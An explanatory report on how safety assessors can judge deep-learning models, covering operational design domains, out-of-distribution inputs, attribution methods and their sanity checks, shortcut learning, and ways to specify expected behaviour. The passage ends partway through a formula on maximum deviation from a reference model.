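# Deep-learning models in safety assessment: judging their transparency, detecting deviation from expected behaviour, and deciding when to trust a result

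## What a safety assessor asks of a deep-learning model

Deep learning produces software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make software that can tell a runway from a motorway, engineers collect thousands of images, mark the runway in each, and let an algorithm adjust a large mathematical function, the deep-learning model, until its outputs match the marks. Such models often do well at tasks for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules, but they are awkward to assess because there are no written rules to check them against.

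A safety assessment is a documented judgement of whether a product, substance or system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For self-driving vehicles and robots, it usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as documented evidence plus a structured chain of arguments. The safety case needs approval before the system goes into service and must stay valid for as long as the system runs. The assessor is the person or body that decides whether a model's output may support the safety decision.

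### Inside a network

The function inside a deep-learning model is a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units. The network takes in numbers, such as the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a photograph. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common function replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a unit using this function might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and a constant of 0.1. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.7, and the unit outputs zero. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's outputs are the network's answer.

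The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a network often has millions or billions of them. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a parameter as an internal variable that affects how a model computes its outputs. A unit's activation is the value it takes for a particular input. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every new input.

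Training sets the parameters by repeatedly comparing the network's output for each training example with the right answer and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A network can reproduce the answers to its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so engineers hold some examples back as test data.

Choosing which examples to hold back from training takes some thought. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a detector that draws a box round the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, used 1,458 images of 5 other runways to guide development, and tested it on 2,212 images of another 79 runways. They split the data by runway because images of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have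 put near-copies of training images in the test set. An assessor who reads "2,212 test images" should therefore also ask how many runways they show.

Machine-learning engineers call the middle set validation data, but FDA calls it tuning data and avoids the word "validation" for it. Validation has a much stronger meaning in safety work. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, uses the international definition, which is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use.

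For each box, the runway detector also outputs a score that engineers call its confidence. Dario and colleagues kept only boxes that scored above 0.695. Engineers choose a cut-off like this to balance false detections against missed runways. The name "confidence" overstates what the score means. The model computes the score from its parameters, just as it computes the corners of the box, and nothing in the calculation ensures that boxes with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

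### Component or evidence

A deep-learning model can be part of the system under assessment, as the runway detector is. Other software computes the aircraft's position from the box, so the box has to be right for the landing to be safe. A model can also provide evidence about something else. A toxicity predictor uses a chemical's structure to estimate whether the chemical is toxic. An LLM judge is a large language model (a network that produces text) that classifies another model's answers as safe or unsafe, so that a developer can grade more answers than people have time to read.

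Drug regulators already treat model output as possible evidence. FDA lists reducing animal toxicology studies among the uses it envisions. *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, reports that FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued joint principles in January 2026 for AI that generates evidence about medicines. The principles are voluntary for now.

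The distinction matters because errors cause harm in different ways. When the model is a component, a wrong output passes directly to the rest of the machine. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, to describe how this can lead to harm. A condition in the scene exposes a weakness in the network, the output is wrong, and the vehicle may then do something hazardous. Whether it does depends on the error. Suppose a car meets a sign that means "stop" but looks unlike any in the training images. The car may drive on if the network misses the sign, but it still stops if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping.

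When a model supplies evidence for a decision, people have a chance to catch its errors before acting on them. How likely they are to do so depends on what other evidence they consult. FDA uses the term "model influence" for the weight of the model's output relative to that other evidence, and illustrates it with two hypothetical cases. In a trial of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, a model alone determines which participants may go home after a dose and which must stay under observation for 24 hours. In a factory, a model checks the fill level of every vial, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong fill level would also be serious, but the model has far less influence on the factory's decision.

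The same model can have both roles. A developer who runs an LLM judge over a few thousand recorded answers before release is using it to collect evidence. If the developer then puts the judge in the live product to block unsafe answers before users receive them, it becomes a component whose own failures need assessing.

### The three questions

In either role, the assessor needs to find out whether anyone can inspect the model's workings, whether its output departs from what it should be, and whether to rely on a particular result.

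Anyone who has the model can easily print every parameter of the runway detector and, for any image, every activation. But the assessor wants to predict from these numbers what the detector will do with a runway whose markings have half worn away, and a printout does not supply that prediction. Explanation methods, which report the input features or internal quantities that contributed to an output, are meant to provide part of what is missing.

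An assessor can detect a departure from expected behaviour only after someone has defined that behaviour, and the definition can change the verdict. For the runway detector, a person marks the true box, and overlap is measured as the area the true and predicted boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Most applications accept an overlap of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because an aircraft needs a more exact position. If the predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, the shared area is 0.8 of a box and the combined area is 1.2, so the overlap is 0.67, which is acceptable under the usual rule but an error under the stricter one. A toxicity predictor presents a different difficulty, because the true answer may be available only if someone runs the laboratory study that the prediction was meant to replace.

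Someone who relies on a model needs to know whether it is right in the case at hand. Suppose a detector finds the runway in 98 of 100 test images. That average doesn't show whether the detector will find the runway in the one image taken by an aircraft on final approach. A regulator using a model to assess one new chemical has the same problem.

### Which inputs the answers cover

The assessor has to specify which inputs each of these questions is about before anyone can answer it. There are three possible sets of inputs, and researchers have often failed to distinguish between them.

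Developers write the operational design domain (ODD) before the model exists. It states the operating conditions the model is designed for, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues require a runway with distinctive markings that is fully visible in the image, clear daylight without fog or rain, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone that starts 3 nautical miles out. These conditions are described in human terms, but the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues point out that no one can specify the conditions at the pixel level, because the possible combinations of light, texture and colour are practically endless.

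The training distribution is the source of the training examples, with its particular mix of places, weather and cameras. An input that could have come from the same source is in-distribution, and one unlike those examples is out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary between the two is unclear. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened ordinary photographs step by step and found no natural point at which to declare them OOD. They even argue that only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution.

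The model scope, which Guérin and colleagues introduced, is the set of inputs on which one given model is in fact right:

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here X is the set of all possible inputs, f(x) is the model's output for input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer. For tasks such as drawing boxes, "right" means acceptably accurate. The definition is precise, but a scope belongs to a single network, and a second network trained on the same data will probably have a different one. Nobody can map the full scope, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input, so testing covers only a sample.

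A traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe shows how the sets differ. The table builds on cases from Hodge and colleagues and from Abrecht and colleagues.

| Sign in front of the car | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Inside the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sign, correctly classified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign with plenty of training images that the network still gets wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
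| New design of stop sign, correctly classified | Yes | No | Yes |
| New design of stop sign, missed | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese sign | No | No | Beside the point: the maker never designed for it |

Hodge and colleagues explain that the failure in the second row can arise when developers pick the training settings that give the best overall score, and those settings leave one sign unlearned. This failure is worrying because a check that compares new images with the training images would pass the sign, which appears in many of the training images. Hodge and colleagues count such gaps as OOD, while Guérin and colleagues call them in-distribution errors. Guérin and colleagues' narrower use of OOD seems better for an assessor, because the remedy for an unfamiliar input (more data, or a refusal to answer) may do nothing for a familiar one that the network gets wrong.

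Both kinds of mismatch appear in measurements. Guérin and colleagues used a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It classified 93.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2. A rule that rejected every photograph brightened by that amount would therefore have discarded about four correct answers for each error it stopped. At a factor of 4, accuracy fell to 37.9%. The network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 photographs it was trained on, or about 0.25%, so it made some errors even on the most familiar inputs.

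The training data may not match the ODD either. Dario and colleagues started with a public set of 12,212 training images made for this task. They checked the aircraft's position and attitude in each image and found that only 7,868 (64%) fell inside the approach cone in which the detector was meant to operate. They removed the rest before training.

### Knowing about a model and relying on it

A model is transparent to the extent that people can know its parameters, training data and test record, and how its developers made their choices. Trustworthiness is whether relying on the model is warranted for a stated use. In its 2023 text, now under revision, NIST treats validity and reliability as the base of trustworthiness and notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate.

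For example, a rule might call a chemical harmless whenever its molecular weight is below 50. Anyone can read that rule and predict exactly what it will do, but it would call hydrogen cyanide harmless, because its molecular weight is 27. Conversely, there may be a network whose parameters nobody can interpret, but which independent testers have tried on a great many runways within a narrow ODD and found to err very rarely. Those test results could make it reasonable to rely on the network inside that ODD.

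The tests still require some openness. NIST adds that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate. For example, an assessor who does not know which runways appear in the training images cannot tell whether the 79 test runways are new to the detector, so the test result means little. FDA therefore asks companies to describe how they developed a model and what data they used, in more detail where a wrong decision would do more harm. A developer can provide this information even if the network's individual parameters cannot be interpreted.

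## Why the parameters are hard to interpret and how far explanations help

In aviation, developers of ordinary software write down what it must do and record which code does it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises the principle behind DO-178, the widely used standard for aircraft software: every line of code must trace to a requirement, and every requirement to some code. A reviewer can take a requirement such as "sound a warning below 500 feet", open the lines that implement it and read them. Tracing from code back to requirements exposes any code that serves no requirement.

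A requirement can be traced to a neural network, but not to individual parameters within it. To meet a requirement such as "find the runway in daylight", a training algorithm adjusts the parameters together, and nobody writes any of them to deal with worn markings. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a learned model cannot achieve the traceability objectives of DO-178C, the current version of the standard. How much this matters depends on the harm the software could do. The same paper notes that the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply to Level D software, whose failure has only minor effects, so the missing trace is no obstacle there.

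*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the problem partly to non-determinism, where the same input can produce different outputs. Many language models behave this way, but the runway detector should return the same box each time it receives the same image. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that a network's behaviour comes from its training process and parameters, neither of which the requirements document specifies.

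Regulators have responded by checking the steps where developers still make choices. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with the company Daedalean on a runway detector, and their reports adapt the usual V-shaped process (requirements down to code, then back up through tests) into a W that adds steps for data and training. Developers must show where the data came from, that the data cover the planned operations, that training is repeatable, and that the finished model performs well. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes this "learning assurance" as an adaptation of established development principles. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods would meet the objectives. Even a complete record of how developers made the network doesn't show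 what the network learned from the data.

### What stands between the parameters and their meaning

Suppose a network has two hidden units (units between the input and the output), A and B, and its output is 4 times A's activation minus B's. If an engineer swaps the two units along with their weights, the list of parameters changes, but the output stays the same for every input. A layer of 10 units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output. Rescaling a unit can also change the parameters but not the output. If A's activation is 0.5, it adds 2 to the output. If the engineer doubles A's incoming weights and constant, its activation becomes 1.0, and halving the 4 keeps its contribution at 2.

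A single parameter therefore means nothing on its own, and an assessor cannot keep a list of positions to check for dangerous values. This problem is fairly mild, since the rearranged networks behave identically. The way networks represent concepts is a bigger problem.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into the computations inside networks, reports that single units seem to respond to several kinds of feature. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a combination of units. For example, runway stripes in an image might activate unit 1, rivers unit 2, and hangars both. An engineer who studies unit 1 alone sees it respond to stripes and to hangars, and can't sensibly name it. When both units are active, the image may show hangars, or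 stripes and a river together. The network can still work well enough if stripes and rivers seldom appear in the same image, and combinations let a few units represent many concepts, because ten units contain 45 different pairs. Real networks use graded mixtures of many units, which are much harder to untangle.

Studying larger parts of the network doesn't solve the problem. Sharkey and colleagues describe similar mixing in attention heads, the components that language models use to move information between words. Whole layers seem too coarse a unit, and some representations may span several layers.

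Even a perfect understanding of one network would reveal little about the next one its developer trains, because networks can reach the same test score in different ways. Suppose every stop sign in the training images is both red and octagonal. A network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape will get the same score on test images from the same source, but they will disagree about a sign that has faded to pale pink. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They retrained models while changing little more than the random starting values, and the resulting models scored about equally on ordinary test data but differently on harder tests, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

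### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that a network relies on even though it only goes along with the right answer in the training data and has no real connection to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a well-known case in which a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers in the images that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so the markers helped the model predict it without any information about the lungs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a similar case in which a model for hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

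A hypothetical example shows how much a hospital marker can raise a model's measured performance. Hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 20 of them with pneumonia. A model that reads only the marker gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. A common performance measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The AUC here is 0.76, which could pass for modest diagnostic skill, but within either hospital it is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

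Ordinary testing doesn't catch this if the test images come from the same two hospitals, because the marker works just as well on them. The *Reproducibility study* notes that test sets often contain the same false clues as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. An assessor should ask for X-rays from a third hospital, but these may contain the same clue or may not exist. A method that could detect the marker by examining the model itself would be very useful.

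### How attribution methods work

Attribution methods are the most widely used explanation methods. They give each feature of a single input a score for its contribution to the model's output. For an image, the scores form a map that highlights the important pixels.

The example unit from the previous section can serve as a tiny toxicity predictor. Its inputs are a chemical's fat solubility, s, and its size, z, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and its output is

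f(s, z) = max(0, 2s − 3z + 0.1)

For a chemical with solubility s = 0.5 and size z = 0.2, the output is 0.5. The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Here it is 2 for solubility and −3 for size, so raising solubility by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. At a size of 0.6 with the same solubility, the output and both gradients are zero, as though neither property mattered, but reducing the size below about 0.37 would make the output positive again.

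Integrated gradients is a method designed to avoid this. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of every feature, such as a black image or, here, s = 0 and z = 0. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

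In this formula, x is the input, b is the baseline, j is the feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is the same all along the line, so solubility gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and size gets 0.2 × −3 = −0.6.

SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, in which players earn a sum together and must divide it fairly. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the gain. It adds features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. With both features at their baseline, the predictor outputs 0.1. Adding solubility first raises the output to 1.1 (+1.0), and adding size then lowers it to 0.5 (−0.6). Adding size first lowers the output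 to 0 (−0.1), and adding solubility then raises it to 0.5 (+0.5). The average change is 0.75 for solubility and −0.35 for size.

| Method | Solubility | Size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | no fixed meaning |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.4 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP each produce scores that add up to 0.4, the difference between the model's output for this chemical (0.5) and its output for the baseline (0.1). Researchers call this property completeness. The two methods divide the 0.4 differently, even though the model, chemical and baseline are the same. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but when features interact, there is no single answer to how much solubility contributed.

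Thirty features have over a billion possible combinations, so practical versions of SHAP test a sample of them. They usually replace the features left out of a combination with values from the training data, and the choice of values also affects the scores.

Explanation methods also disagree in real applications. In a review, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) compared methods on three security tasks: spotting anomalies in system logs, predicting malware and detecting images altered to fool a classifier. The methods differed widely in which features they ranked as relevant. An assessor who receives a single attribution map should at least ask what another method would have highlighted.

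### Replacing the parameters with random numbers

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced a network's parameters with random values one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the data test, they compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. They trained the second network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, but it could only guess on new images.

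The networks included Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, and smaller classifiers for clothing and handwritten digits. The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using a late layer of the network, changed a great deal in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it moves back through the layers, produced nearly the same map in the parameter test whether the network's parameters were trained or random. An engineer therefore could not have used it to debug the network.

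With integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the new and original signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Yet people could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The method multiplies an average gradient by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, and its output closely resembled some of the attribution maps. A convincing outline of the right object may therefore have come from the photograph.

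In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) disputed how much the tests prove. They showed that a method that outputs random noise easily passes the parameter test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also explained why a faithful map might change less than expected. If the lower layers, which the test has not yet randomized, don't respond to a patch of empty lake, the randomized layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should still leave it blank. Binder and colleagues then covered the highlighted regions with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. On this test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

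*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks with several objects in the image. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods that remove features and measure the effect, such as SHAP, pass reliably. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats the tests as necessary for calling something an explanation, but adds that a method can pass both and be uninformative for the job at hand. Binder and colleagues' results suggest that even calling the tests necessary is slightly too strong. An assessor has good reason to question a method further if it fails, but can conclude very little if it passes.

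### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Assessors usually want to learn from an explanation whether changing a feature would change the model's output, and in which direction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably show this for models as flexible as neural networks.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness forces that feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two models:

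f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature scores 1 in both. But at the input, the first model's output rises with x (slope 1) and the second's falls (slope −1), so the user cannot tell from the score whether a slightly larger x would raise or lower the output. A feature can also score zero where the output is changing steeply. The model 10x − 10x² outputs 0 at both points, so its only feature scores zero, although its slope at x = 1 is −10.

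Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to any method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Someone who uses such a method's scores to infer how the model behaves near an input cannot in general do better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of clinical trials that made this mistake, taking scores near zero as proof that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

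The theorem covers the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on networks trained on real data than on specially chosen curves. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, training ten networks on each and taking 20 test examples per network. For each feature they tested, they found the true behaviour by changing the feature slightly and observing the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input, did better on some of the tabular data sets. On the images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because it concerned individual pixels, and a user who only wants to know which broad region matters might get better results.

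They recommend instead changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. If it can, their formula gives a 92% chance of discovering this with five random trials, and the method never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten features together, such as ten pixels under a watermark, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs. That is still practical for many networks, but the user must already suspect the watermark.

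### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this difficulty in a 2022 study. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they added a cue to the images of one class, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, which the network could use as a shortcut. They then confirmed that the network relied on it. They classed a network as relying on a shortcut if adding the cue to an ordinary image switched the answer to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

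When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the network tagged images, the maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the actual map and an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The maps were much less reliable for the blurred background.

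The maps for the clean networks also highlighted the tag, although these networks were not using it. For the dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 on the network that ignored it. A bright patch over a hospital tag therefore doesn't establish that the model depends on the tag. To find out, the user would have to remove the tag and see whether the answer changes.

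Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from clean networks with maps from networks that had learned a shortcut. They used ordinary images without the cue, to mimic an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut, and concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer. The results are less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods on the hand X-rays the similarity between the clean and shortcut-taking networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ somewhat. But the engineer would have only one network and no clean one to compare it with.

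Their experiment with people is more persuasive. They showed 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, the outputs of a dog classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants also saw explanations, which were of three types. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance. The third type listed the training images that most influenced the answer. The median ratings were as follows.

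| Explanation shown | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts became less enthusiastic about the model when they saw explanations, but their median rating did not fall below the midpoint of the scale. Only those who were warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV could help them because someone had already included the right concept in the list it tested.

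*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this finding. It argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts effectively, and proposes a way to compare different types of method at this task. Researchers have since had some success with sound recordings too. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise emotions in speech, using recordings with coughs planted in them. The explanations picked out the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example clip, the explanation for a network trained without the planted coughs centred on the word "great", though it also gave the cough some importance.

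The most promising newer methods look for patterns across many explanations, so that nobody has to notice the clue in a single map. SpRAy, an early example, groups the maps of many images to reveal the different strategies a model uses. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) applies a related idea to sound, using language models that can process audio. Its experiments used five planted clues, and the classifiers relied on shortcuts in four cases. The procedure described three of these shortcuts precisely, reported the fourth, wind, as "a continuous sound", and raised no false alarms. That is a good result for a small controlled trial, and the user doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance. But researchers had planted these clues, and a real shortcut may be less distinct, or spread across the whole recording.

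For text, *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts by examining the model's mistakes. It takes a cue that might be a shortcut to a particular label and finds examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. If the model relies on the cue, it will mislabel these examples unusually often. Suppose an LLM judge reviews 200 unsafe answers that include an apology and passes 60 of them as safe, which is 30%. It also reviews 800 unsafe answers without an apology and passes 80, or 10%. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance in samples of this size, so the apology is worth testing. *UNMASK* then confirms or dismisses the suspicion by editing the text and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this final experiment, and *UNMASK* adds a quick screening test to choose which cues to try it on.

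### Taking the network apart

Attribution mostly relates a network's output to its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that Sharkey and colleagues reviewed, try to work out the computation inside the network. They split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, for example by changing the part and observing the effect.

Interpreting a network's parameters has worked on small problems. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which in essence treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Most people would instead add 9 and 5 and subtract 12, and nobody had guessed the network's method before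 the researchers worked it out.

Superposition becomes a problem again in larger networks. A popular response, sparse dictionary learning, rewrites the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each pattern will match a single concept, since the units themselves do not. Sharkey and colleagues think current methods of splitting up networks still lack solid theoretical foundations.

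More than one explanation of this kind may also fit the same network. Suppose units A and B both signal that stripes are present, and the next layer responds if either is active. An engineer who switches off A sees no change and concludes that the next layer relies on B alone. A colleague who switches off B concludes that it relies on A alone. Both explanations are consistent with an experiment but leave out half of the mechanism. Switching off both units would reveal the mistake here, but a large network has far too many combinations of parts to test them all.

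Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A safety assessor needs to predict behaviour on new inputs. In early 2025 they judged that the field was still far from meeting most of its goals. Its methods can give an engineer good ideas about what to test, and detectors can use activations without anyone having to interpret them. A developer who offers an account of a network's internals as proof of safety should also have to show what the account predicted correctly on inputs not used to produce it.

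### Interpretable models or well-tested opaque ones

Some researchers think safety-critical decisions shouldn't depend on explanations of opaque models. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. She also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data are meaningful measurements in a table, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complicated one.

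Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, list the models that most researchers would accept as fully interpretable: a small set of rules, a decision tree of limited depth, and a linear model that uses few features. Assessors can follow every step of these models and restore something like the trace from requirement to code. The simple structure also lets them calculate the model's largest deviation from a trusted reference model. The size limits are essential because a tree with 50,000 branches is, in practice, as opaque as a network. Jia and colleagues also warn that people struggle with nominally interpretable models when the features are too many or of very different kinds, which is common in healthcare.

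One argument for using opaque models is that some tasks have no good simple model. Bhusal and colleagues observe that complex networks often outperform interpretable models on raw data such as system logs. Images are a clearer example, since nobody has written a short list of rules that finds a runway from pixel colours. Supporters of opaque models can also point out that people rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed what it did.

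The aspirin comparison is imperfect because people's bodies don't change much from one hospital to the next, while the cues available to a network can change completely, as they did with the chest X-rays. For an opaque model, passing a test is strong evidence only if the test would have exposed reliance on a shortcut. Such a test needs data from places and equipment not used in training, and deliberate changes to the cues the model might be exploiting.

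Jia and colleagues used explanations to support a safety case for a system that helps clinicians decide when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. Clinicians could check, for example, whether the predictions relied on medically sensible factors. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in such a case but not sufficient to assure safety. That seems right, provided the developer confirms anything important in the explanations by changing the input and running the model again.

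Rudin's argument still gives the assessor a reason to ask for a comparison with a simpler model. If a toxicity predictor works from a few dozen measured properties, the developer can train a small decision tree on the same data and report how much less accurate it is. If the difference is negligible, the developer will find it hard to justify the opaque model. The runway detector has no such simple alternative, so the argument for using it has to rest on how it behaves.

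## Stating the expected behaviour and finding the largest deviation from it

To judge a network by its behaviour, an assessor needs a statement of what that behaviour should be. For ordinary software, requirements documents provide one. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, consider a formal specification generally infeasible for a model that learns its task from examples. Developers can still specify part of the behaviour with rules on outputs, required invariances, a reference model or a trusted set.

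### Four ways to write it down

A rule on outputs limits what the model may output for a stated range of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes examples from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. If the readings lie within certain ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range. The assessor can check such a rule even on inputs whose right answer is unknown. However, a rule that always holds usually has to be loose. For example, if the rule allows estimates of 0 to 200 hours for a badly worn bearing, an estimate of 190 hours passes even if the bearing will fail in 20.

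An invariance states how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. If an engineer shifts a runway image ten pixels to the right, the predicted box should also move ten pixels to the right. Engineers call this a metamorphic test. It also works without knowing the right answer, because it only compares two outputs. Collins uses two such requirements. One requires the estimate to remain stable when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. The other, monotonicity, requires the estimate to move in the right direction when the input shifts by 5% to 20%.

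A model can pass these tests by being consistently wrong. A toxicity predictor that outputs 0.1 for every chemical satisfies any requirement that its output stay the same. The requirement can also be mistaken. Mirroring a photograph of a dog should not change a classifier's output, but mirroring a "turn left" sign should, because it changes the sign's meaning.

A reference model gives an expected output for every input, so comparing a new model with it can expose problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. The comparison misses any error that both models make, and it also flags inputs where the new model is better.

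A trusted set consists of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. It is useful when nobody can write a rule or find a reference, as with activations inside a network. A large difference from the set means something is unusual, though not necessarily wrong. A fault present in the set will look normal.

### The maximum deviation

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the comparison with a reference model into an optimisation problem:

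max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

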